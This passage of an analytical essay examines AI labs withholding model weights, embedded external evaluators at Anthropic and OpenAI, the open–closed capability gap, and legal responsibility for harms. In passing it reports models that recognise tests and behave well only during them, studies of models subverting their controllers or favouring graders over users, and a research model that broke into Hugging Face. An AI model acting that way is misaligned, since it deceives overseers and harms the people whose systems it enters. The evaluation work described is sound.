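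Anthropic's policy of covertly limiting Claude Fable 5 angered people who rarely agree. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Lambert calling the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, feared for researchers who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard noted that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a wider worry about academic research.

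Anthropic apologised the next day and promised that the service would openly pass flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, as it already did for sensitive questions about biology and cybersecurity. Software using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. But Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company now also cited national security, since foreign adversaries might use Claude to improve their chips. Lambert welcomed the quick change but thought it did not fully restore the trust the company had lost.

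The secrecy would have especially harmed anyone measuring the model. Suppose a university tested Fable 5 on 100 AI engineering tasks, of which it would complete 60 at full strength. If Anthropic's hidden limits applied to half the tasks and halved the success rate on those, the university would record 45 and have no way to notice the error. It might then tell a government that AI was further from speeding up its own development than it was. Under the revised policy, the university can see which answers came from Opus 4.8 and exclude them, but it still can't measure Fable 5 on those 50 tasks unless Anthropic lifts the restriction.

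### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer can give selected outsiders much deeper access without publishing anything. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report.

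Testing a nearly finished model can also come too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that no such test could have caught the problem behind the intrusion at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so they may behave well only during them, a difficulty that Bengio and colleagues also report. Apollo proposes putting outside evaluators in the developer's offices with the same access as employees.

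Anthropic started to do this in October. It chose METR and gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. METR publishes its own conclusions, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can still require METR to remove certain sensitive material (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

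METR has already learned something from a company's private documents that it could not have learned from model weights. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. A confidential version of the report expressed more doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR used figures from the confidential version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Weights contain no record of how fast a company is working. In November most of the METR staff on a further assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The public got that conclusion with little of the evidence behind it, so other scientists can't check METR's reasoning.

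Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to give up the audit. METR's willingness to correct a figure Anthropic had made public suggests that it is not captive, though this is only one case. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement seems the more serious weakness, because METR would lose its evidence just when the two sides disagreed most.

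OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company selected four organisations in November: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

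Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. It can use a handful of models and read their chains of thought. OpenAI approves each team member and decides whether to grant further access. It may also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should help readers judge how much it could have missed.

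Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the people who control them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly.

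METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its work. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, which outsiders can't do through a hosted service. But the main audience for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He is glad the programme exists but concludes that it breaks Altman's promise.

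These schemes are good for answering a few important questions about one company, but they are a poor replacement for science in general. Dunivin counted more than 45,000 papers that used language models in the first half of 2026, on whatever their authors found interesting, while Anthropic and Apollo have each announced a team of six. A student with an unusual idea about how models represent time has no realistic chance of working inside OpenAI to test it.

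### Older open models as stand-ins

Outside researchers may not need a closed model's weights to study how language models work in general. Open-weight models are often good enough for that, even if they are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a new safeguard fails on Qwen after an hour of retraining, its inventor has reason not to assume that it would work on Claude. But the same experiment can't show that Claude's own safeguards would fail, since Anthropic trained Claude differently.

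Stand-ins are least useful when the question is about a new ability. Suppose a newly released closed model conceals its mistakes in a way no earlier model could, and an open model with the same ability appears nine months later. If a study of the open model takes six months, its results arrive 15 months after the public began using the closed one. By then the developer may well have replaced the closed model. The findings could help with later models, but they would come too late to protect people who used the closed one.

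Researchers may also be studying models much less capable than the best open ones. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay noticed that safety researchers mostly used small models. Dunivin's figures don't record model size, but in the first half of 2026 Moonshot's Kimi family appeared in only 0.1 per cent of papers that used a single model family and 4.8 per cent of the others. If researchers lack the hardware to run larger models, a grant for computing time would help them more than the release of another very large model's weights.

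Some research needs more than a model's final weights. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo found that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour the preferences of whoever grades them over the instructions of their users. To see such a trend, researchers need versions of the model from several stages of training, which developers don't have to release when they publish the final weights.

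Researchers who use open models also depend on the companies that release them, which are now mostly Chinese. Those companies could stop releasing models, or the US government could revive the ban it considered in 2026. Researchers would keep the copies they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind the frontier each month.

### Whether withholding forecloses research

Konwinski writes that universities are "essentially unable to access" state-of-the-art systems built on their own research. This is close to the truth for anyone who wants to look inside those models, but too strong if access includes hosted use, since papers that study several families of models regularly include GPT, Gemini and Claude. The table shows what a researcher without a special agreement can do in each case.

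| Study | With hosted access only | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something | Possible | Possible |
| Measure how it usually behaves | Possible, but the developer may change the service | Possible |
| Test whether safeguards survive retraining | Only as far as the developer's fine-tuning service allows | Possible, with enough hardware |
| Trace its internal computation | Needs permission | Possible, though some questions need the training data |
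| Repeat a result exactly years later | Only if the developer keeps the old version running | Possible, if someone keeps a copy |
| Follow its behaviour through training | Needs permission | Needs permission, unless the developer also publishes earlier versions |
| Check how the company monitors it internally | Needs permission | Needs permission |

A developer could allow almost any of these studies by inviting the right people in, or by promising to keep old versions available for several years. Michaelov and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no provider had made such a promise. Most scientists will never get an invitation, so for them a study that needs permission is little different in practice from one that is impossible. The need for permission also affects which questions people ask, because a company is more likely to invite evaluators who will help it improve its product than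 critics who want to show that its safety claims are false.

Whether losing this research puts other people at greater risk depends on how many copies of a model are repaired after someone finds a flaw. Suppose a hosted model has a dangerous flaw that the developer's staff have a 70 per cent chance of finding within a year, and outsiders with the weights would have an independent 40 per cent chance. Together, they would have an 82 per cent chance of finding it. But if the developer published the weights to let outsiders look, a repair would reach only the copies whose holders installed it. If half of them did, an average of 41 per cent of copies would be repaired. If the developer kept the weights to itself, there would be a 70 per cent chance of a repair that reached every user.

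If the developer instead let the same outsiders study the weights on its premises, the chance of a repair for everyone would be 82 per cent. The numbers are invented and leave out what outsiders might learn about other models. Even so, people worried about flaws in a hosted model should probably want more scientists to have supervised access to its weights, and shouldn't assume that publication would make them safer.

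Those people have a better claim to such inspections than researchers have on grounds of curiosity. The company already exposes them to the model, as the locksmith exposes her neighbours when she rents out her machine, so they can reasonably ask for someone the company doesn't control to examine the model.

The same is true of some models that a company withholds altogether. Without OpenAI's help, no independent scientist could have tested the research model that broke into Hugging Face. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but its agreement bars it from publishing any results about such models. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds a danger to another company, that company will have to rely on OpenAI to warn it.

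## Whether withholding concentrates capability

Having to rely on OpenAI for a warning would matter less if other organisations could soon match its best models. But Jeremy Howard expected a developer's private model to help it pull further ahead.

### How a lead could feed itself

Suppose a developer trains the best model in the world and keeps the weights private. Customers who want to use the model have to buy access from the developer, which can charge much more than the model costs to run. If the developer published the weights, other companies could host the same model, and competition would push the price down. Withholding therefore raises revenue only while customers can't get something nearly as good elsewhere.

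The developer can spend the revenue on chips to train its next model. Todd (2026) called this a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. This works only if the developer can buy enough chips and doesn't need them all to serve its existing customers. It gives the developer an advantage only if rivals can't raise as much from investors or from some other business.

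While a developer withholds a model's weights, its own staff use the model to write code and run experiments. This speeds up their research if such work was holding them back, but helps much less if they were mostly waiting for chips. It puts them ahead of rival researchers only if the rivals have to use worse tools.

The developer also learns, months before anyone else, what the next generation of models can do and which training methods worked. Anthropic evidently thinks such knowledge is valuable. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed much of the evidence to protect what it called "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

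The developer's lead will grow only if it also advances faster than rivals learn its methods. Rivals can learn them when researchers change jobs or publish papers, and anyone can study what a released model does. If rivals could copy each advance within six months, the developer might stay six months ahead for years without getting further ahead.

Hosted access brings in revenue, but it also lets rivals see what the model can do. If the developer withholds the model altogether, it earns nothing from it, but it can still use the model to speed up research, and rivals remain unsure what the model can do. A developer could get most of the benefits of both approaches by using each new model in-house for a while and then selling access to it.

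### How far behind open models are

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from about three months to a year. Bengio and colleagues put it at less than one year in February 2026, although a chart in the same work shows about one year. That chart uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into a single score. Epoch's own analysis of the index found an average lag of three months in October 2025, and a repeat in May 2026 found four months, so the estimate depends a lot on the method.

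The gap is wider on some skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives the British AI Security Institute's estimate for cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more estimates from the autumn.

| Who measured it | When | What they compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
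| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | General ability | Less than a year |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Closed developers have kept their lead so far, and six months, the figure Scott Alexander uses, is a reasonable summary of its size. The table doesn't show that the lead is growing, because the later estimates mostly measure different skills than the earlier ones. On Epoch's general index, the lead went from three months to four, which is too small a change to prove much.

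### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and its *Kimi-K3* (2026) advertised the model as the first open one of its size. Fortune (2026) put it at 2.7 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4.

Moonshot admitted that K3 "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AI World. But those models were only weeks old, and K3 came first or second on most tests of coding and autonomous work when compared with the previous generation, including Claude Opus 4.8. Independent testers at Artificial Analysis rated it about level with Opus 4.8. AI World concluded that the gap had shrunk to roughly one release cycle. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned on launch day that early tests might overstate K3's reliability in real work.

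K3 probably did more to threaten closed developers' revenue than to close the gap in ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 when it drew wide attention in January 2025. They think K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. A customer who can do that work with an open model has less reason to pay Anthropic's prices, which weakens the flywheel at its first step, revenue.

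Closed developers may still keep many of these customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores, and predicts that they will dominate where each user constantly brings new problems. It also predicts that Chinese open-weight companies will run short of money first, possibly before the end of 2026, and that their models will show the effects three to nine months later. If so, open models may not get much closer to closed ones than K3 for some time.

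### Models that only their developer can use

All these comparisons leave out models that nobody outside the developer can use. METR listed several of Anthropic's in an appendix. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the score of one, Model 4, which finished training in September or October. It scored 178.6 on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, against 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best public model in the comparison. Anthropic's scores were rising by about 29 points a year, so the 4.1-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress.

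dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, compared two other unreleased models with public models that had the same dates on METR's graph. Those gaps were only 1.6 and 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. The commenter took each pair to be two versions of the same underlying model, in which case the comparison says little about how long Anthropic holds a new model back.

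If seven weeks is typical, Anthropic's staff are nearly two months ahead of its customers and between seven and eight months ahead of people who rely on open weights. Customers share most of the longer lead because they have hosted access. But the figures come from one company over a few months, and a developer could choose to wait much longer. The firms in Project Glasswing also shared a similar private lead when they got Mythos Preview before everyone else.

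### Why months can understate a lead

A six-month lead is a larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster. Suppose the best closed models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, about their pace since late 2024. A six-month lead is then a gap of 7 points. If closed models start gaining 28 points a year and open models stay six months behind, the gap grows to 14 points.

Open models might not keep up, however. Suppose they start 7 points, or six months, behind and continue to gain 14 points a year while closed models speed up to 28. After a year, open models are 21 points behind, but closed models passed the open models' new score only nine months earlier. The lead has tripled in points but grown by half in months.

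When closed models' scores jump suddenly, measuring the gap in months can also make it look small. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time since a closed model first scored at least as high as a given open model. By that measure, the open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because its score of 51 on Artificial Analysis's index matched GPT-5.4's, even though Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

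If, for example, the best closed model jumps from 150 to 158 in January and an open model reaches 151 in May, the open model counts as four months behind because closed models first passed 151 in January, even though it is still 7 points short of the January model. Something similar may have affected Epoch AI's estimate of four months. Epoch put the average gap over the same period at 8 points and compared it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

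How much a lead matters also depends on what people do with the model. In October, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could do this with a model well behind the best, but a defender trying to find the flaws first would care much more about having the best one.

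### Whether AI is speeding up its own developers

METR's November assessment is the best evidence on whether a private model speeds up research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated a twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

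The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that the yearly gain on the index rose from 15 points to 29 after October 2025. METR estimated that the gain had grown by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

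METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which would be about 11 of the 14 extra points a year. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

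*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing LessWrong thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. Perhaps Anthropic was just late to benefit from the method used to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor a year or so later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and also attributed it to reasoning models.

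METR had interviews and internal data that the LessWrong writer did not, so its view deserves more weight. But outsiders can't check most of that evidence, and the public graph fits both explanations. AI is probably helping Anthropic's researchers a lot, though the 80 per cent figure is only an informed guess.

If the rival explanation is right, it counts against the idea that being ahead helps a company get further ahead. OpenAI dominated for a while after its models sped up, and it kept the weights of its best ones private, but it still lost the lead to Anthropic. A company's advantage from using its own models for research might last longer, because it would improve with each new model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating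 AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If that happened, even a six-month lead could be decisive.

Still, AI can speed up all the leading companies at once without widening the gaps between them, since OpenAI and Google also have powerful models of their own. But a laboratory that relies on open weights would get its research help from models about six months older, and it couldn't simply rent a better one, because Anthropic restricts the use of Fable 5 for frontier AI research.

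### Chips, data and distribution

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that openness does little by itself to spread power, because most of it stays with whoever owns the chips, the data and the means of reaching customers. A start-up that downloads Kimi K3, for example, needs dozens of specialised chips to run it. It will probably rent them from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which probably bought them from Nvidia. Microsoft can also put a model of its choice in front of everyone who uses its office software, which the start-up can't do. This may help explain why Nvidia and Microsoft were so willing to lead the July letter in favour of open weights.

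The argument is strong, but renting chips leaves the start-up freer than renting a closed model. If the cloud company raises its prices, the start-up can take its copy of K3 to a competitor. The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year or less before. So the cost of chips affects who has the newest abilities more than it affects who will have those same abilities a year later.

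Training compute follows a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026. Its estimate for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is about eleven times as high, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5 scored 150. If the estimates are roughly right, catching up with an earlier model takes far less compute than building the best one.

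Catching up is cheaper partly because later developers know what is possible and partly because they can imitate earlier models. In distillation, a developer sends a closed model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires hosted access to the model, but not its weights. A company that sells access to its model therefore helps rivals copy some of its abilities. Rivals get no answers to train on if the company withholds the model altogether. Distillation can keep a follower close behind, but it is a poor way to overtake, because a follower can't imitate a model before its developer offers it to customers.

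### Withholding or the cost of computing

If every closed developer published its weights on the day it finished a model, the six-month gap between open and closed models would disappear, so withholding is responsible for essentially all of it. Large companies and governments would run the newest models themselves. Most small firms would have to rent them from a host, much as they rent closed models now. They would gain lower prices, a choice of hosts and the freedom to alter the model, but often not much new ability.

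Publishing the weights would have less effect on who could build the next model. A university with Claude's weights still couldn't afford to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a successor. OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and a few others could use the weights at once, because they already have the chips and the staff. The gap between the leading companies would probably narrow, but there wouldn't be many more of them.

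METR's estimate gives a rough upper limit on how much Anthropic's research gains from exclusive use of its models. If AI assistance adds about 11 points a year, withholding accounts only for the part of those 11 points that rivals can't get from their own models or open ones. Nobody has measured that part. It is probably well below 11 points for Google and OpenAI, and larger for a company that has only open models.

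Withholding also concentrates capability indirectly, because customers who couldn't get closed models elsewhere paid for some of the chips that closed developers own today. But this can't be the main reason so few companies have enough chips. Google and Meta built up their computing power largely with advertising revenue, and Meta did so while publishing the weights of its best models.

The cost of computing therefore seems to be most of the reason so few organisations can build a leading model. Because of withholding, everyone else gets the weights months later, and the developer sets the terms of access in the meantime. Withholding could contribute more to the concentration if AI takes over more of the research. A private model would then be worth more to its developer for research than as a product, and the developer would have less reason to sell access to it.

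## Who is responsible for the harm that follows each choice

If a developer stops selling access to its best model because the model is worth more as a research tool, nobody outside the company can use it for protection. Criminals may then harm people whom the model could have protected, just as they may use a published model to harm others. Both cases raise the question of how much the developer is to blame.

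### Two deaths

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and criminals use the model to break into a hospital. They shut down its records, and a patient, Ruth, dies because her doctors can't see which drugs she is taking. In another town, Clara dies in the same way. The criminals who attacked her hospital used ordinary tools and a software flaw that nobody else had noticed. Another developer's model would have found the flaw, but that developer let no outsiders use it.

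The criminals are the most obvious people to blame for both deaths. Publishing the model contributed to Ruth's death only if the attack would otherwise have failed or never happened. If the criminals could have carried out the same attack with another open model, the release did not contribute to her death, even if the police find a copy of the published model on the criminals' computers.

Withholding contributed to Clara's death only if access would have saved her, which would have taken several steps. Someone would have had to find the flaw by running the model on the hospital's software. The supplier would then have had to repair it, and the hospital would have had to install the repair before the criminals struck. If the chances of success at each step were 80, 50 and 50 per cent, the chance of saving Clara would have been

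$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.2.$$

Repairing software flaws may be harder than finding them. A ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt reports that Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April 2026 alone, and was finding flaws faster than the company could repair them. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. It also describes a week of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and others, which suggested that hurried repairs were breaking systems. A hospital that installed such a repair might lose its records without being attacked.

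Ruth's developer had complete control of its model until it published the weights, and very little afterwards. Clara's developer could have checked the software itself or let the hospital do so at any time before the attack, but it couldn't make the supplier hurry.

Both developers could foresee that someone would be harmed, though not that it would be Ruth or Clara. Clara's developer would be much more to blame if it had run the model on her hospital's software, found the flaw and told nobody. It would then have known about a specific danger that it might have removed with a short message to the supplier. Unfortunately, this gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer that the developer not look for such flaws.

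### Why victims of withholding are hard to name

If the police catch Ruth's attackers, they can look for the model's files or a record of what it did, though the attackers may have altered or deleted their copy. Clara's attackers never had the withheld model, so nothing on their computers would lead an investigator to it, and her family may never learn that it existed.

Someone with access to the withheld model could sometimes test whether it would have found the flaw in the hospital's software. They could give the model the old version without saying where the flaw was, and count how often the model found it. Finding it in 18 of 20 attempts would be good evidence that the model could have found the flaw in time, though not that the supplier would have repaired it. The hospital could run this test itself if the developer later sold access. If the developer never lets anyone else use the model,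 only its own staff can run the test, and they have little reason to. It is even harder to identify a patient who died because researchers without the model took an extra year to find a treatment.

The difference in evidence can make people badly misjudge how much harm each choice does. In the earlier example of marginal risk, investigators would trace all eleven attacks to the published model, although its release had added only one. Suppose instead that eleven attacks happen while a developer withholds a model that would have prevented one of them. Investigators would trace none of the eleven to the developer. Each choice led to one extra attack, but the public would probably blame publication for eleven and withholding for none.

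It is reasonable to want good evidence before blaming a particular developer for a particular death, and few people would punish Clara's developer over a one-in-five chance that access would have saved her. But a developer deciding whether to offer access should still count that chance. If 100 patients were going to die as Clara did, access would save about 20 of them, even if no one could ever tell which 20. Similarly, a highway engineer deciding whether to put a crash barrier on a dangerous bend can't name the drivers it would save, but she is still expected to count them.

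### Responsibility and control

In July 2026 Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argued in *Responsibility follows control* that responsibility for harm done by AI should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choices. A model's developer controls its training and release, while a site that distributes the weights controls how it checks the files. A company that builds a product with the model decides what data and tools the model can reach, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it. Several of them may share responsibility for the same incident because each had a chance to prevent it.

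Buytaert takes Drupal as his example. Someone who uses it to run a fraudulent website is responsible for the fraud, and the Drupal project isn't. But when somebody privately reports a security flaw in Drupal, the project's security team keeps it secret until a fix is ready, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to install it. So even a project devoted to openness withholds some information from its users for a short time, for their benefit.

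Under this principle, a developer that publishes its weights is still responsible for doing so, because it controlled that choice even if it controls very little afterwards. Similarly, a driver who jumps out of a moving lorry can no longer steer it but is still responsible for having jumped. Buytaert accepts that a release could be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control, but he would let governments block one only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

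He doesn't apply the principle to people who come to harm because a developer withheld a model. The principle extends easily to people harmed by a hosted model's customers, because the provider can monitor those customers and suspend their accounts. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that developers should have to reduce the risks of their models to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights. On that view, a company still has its obligations after publishing the weights, though it would have more ways to meet them if it had kept control.

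The principle is harder to extend to Clara. Her developer kept complete control of its model, but not necessarily all the responsibility, because being able to help people doesn't by itself make anyone responsible for them. A surgeon on holiday could probably save somebody's life at the nearest hospital, but we don't hold her responsible for everyone who dies there while she is away. If we did, the most skilled people would have the heaviest duties, and some might decide not to learn surgery.

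Buytaert's own reasoning also suggests a limit, because he says the choices that matter "determine whether harm is possible at all". Criminals could have attacked Clara's hospital even if her developer had never trained a model, so the developer controlled one way of preventing the harm but not whether it was possible.

That kind of control still matters, because the developer can't claim it was powerless. It matters more if the developer also stops others from helping. Suppose the surgeon is on a small island and has the only key to its operating theatre. She may be free to stay at the beach, but if another doctor asks for the key, she needs a good reason to refuse. A developer is in a similar position if nobody else has a model as good and its contracts stop its partners from using the model to help others.

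The developer's control also depends on what it knows. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while they can still change the outcome. Clara's developer may not have known that her hospital used the faulty software. Once the hospital asked for help, somebody at the company could weigh the request and would be responsible for the answer. But a company that has kept the model's existence secret can't cite a lack of requests as evidence that nobody needed it.

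### What American law requires

If Clara's family sued in the United States, their first obstacle would be that American tort law, which decides when people must pay for injuries to others, imposes no general duty to rescue. Courts often consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d.) (Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm)*, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 37, people who haven't created a risk have no duty of care towards those it threatens, unless one of the exceptions in sections 38 to 44 applies. These sections were not written with AI in mind, so the last column of the table is an extrapolation.

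| Section | When a duty can arise | Which developers it might reach |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | A statute requires someone to protect others | One that ignores a law on access or warnings, if a legislature passes one |
| 39 | Someone's earlier conduct created a continuing risk | One whose earlier model the attackers are using |
| 40 | Someone has a special relationship with the victim, as an innkeeper has with a guest | Possibly one that runs the hospital's systems, but not one that is a stranger to it |
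| 41 | Someone has a special relationship with the person who poses the danger, as an employer has with an employee | One whose own employee misuses the model; probably not one whose customer does |
| 42 | Someone undertook to reduce the victim's risk | One that carelessly withdraws protection from a customer |
| 43 | Someone undertook a service for another party that should protect the victim | One that a software supplier hired to check the hospital's software |
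| 44 | Someone took charge of a helpless person | Hardly any |

Section 42 is probably the most important for companies that sell hosted access. A developer that undertakes to reduce a hospital's risk must take reasonable care if carelessness would leave the risk higher than before, or if the hospital relies on the service. Both conditions seem to fit the hospital described earlier, which dismissed half its security team, then lost its account and ended up less safe than before. A developer that lets no outsiders use its model has made no such undertaking, so the law may treat it more leniently than one that helped and then stopped.

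The rules cover physical and emotional harm, so they fit a patient's death better than a hospital's lost revenue. Much also depends on what counts as creating a risk. Stapleton (2009), in *The Restatement's Risk Architecture*, warned that a judge might think anyone whose conduct was a factual cause of an injury must have created a risk of it. Clara's family could then argue that the developer's refusal was such a cause, which would leave very little of the rule that there is no general duty to rescue. If the judge instead compared Clara's danger with the danger she would have faced had the developer never built the model, the developer would have created no risk to her.

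Ruth's family would find the first step easier, because it is more plausible that publishing a model criminals can use creates a risk. But they would still have to show that the developer was careless, and the developer would reply that the criminals had chosen to attack. Private citizens ordinarily have no duty to protect others from crime. In a landlord case reproduced in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, a law-school teaching text, the court explained that it would be unfair to hold private citizens responsible for criminal acts they did not anticipate. That reasoning protects a developer less if its own tests had shown that its model would be useful to criminals.

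In August 2026, California's Supreme Court considered a complaint much like Clara's, but about a drug. Gilead sold TDF, an HIV drug that could damage the kidneys and bones, and was also testing an alternative called TAF. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and began selling it in 2015. Patients injured by TDF alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer and had delayed it to earn as much as it could from its patent on TDF. Gilead replied that its early results had not shown TAF to be safer. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Justice Groban wrote for the majority that the company owed the patients no duty of care in deciding when to develop TAF.

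The majority doubted that Gilead could have known in 2004 which drug was safer, because its only human trial of TAF had lasted 14 days and involved 30 people. It cited government figures that imply only 8 to 10 per cent of drugs tested in second-phase trials go on to do well enough in the third phase to seek approval. Any harm from the delay therefore depended on uncertain results and other people's decisions. The majority also feared that a duty to develop safer drugs would distort research. Justice Evans dissented and thought a jury should decide what Gilead had known.

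A developer that already uses a finished model would find it harder to make Gilead's argument, because it can measure what the model finds. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) stresses that the decision depended heavily on TAF being unapproved and untested on a large scale. But the patients had taken one of Gilead's drugs, whereas Clara had no connection to the developer. The ruling doesn't concern AI and doesn't bind courts in other states, so it can't settle whether a developer is liable for withholding a model.

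Groban repeats an earlier ruling that courts should look at whether someone's "entire conduct created a risk of harm", rather than at a single act or omission. That could still matter to companies that sell hosted access. If a company's service had helped the attackers, a court might consider that service together with the company's refusal to help the hospital.

Even if a court recognised a duty, Clara's family would normally have to prove that access would more likely than not have saved her. Her chance was one in five, so they would lose. The families of all 100 patients in her position would lose too, although access would have saved about 20 of them. Court outcomes are therefore a poor measure of how much harm a decision did.

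### A secret that officials have to justify

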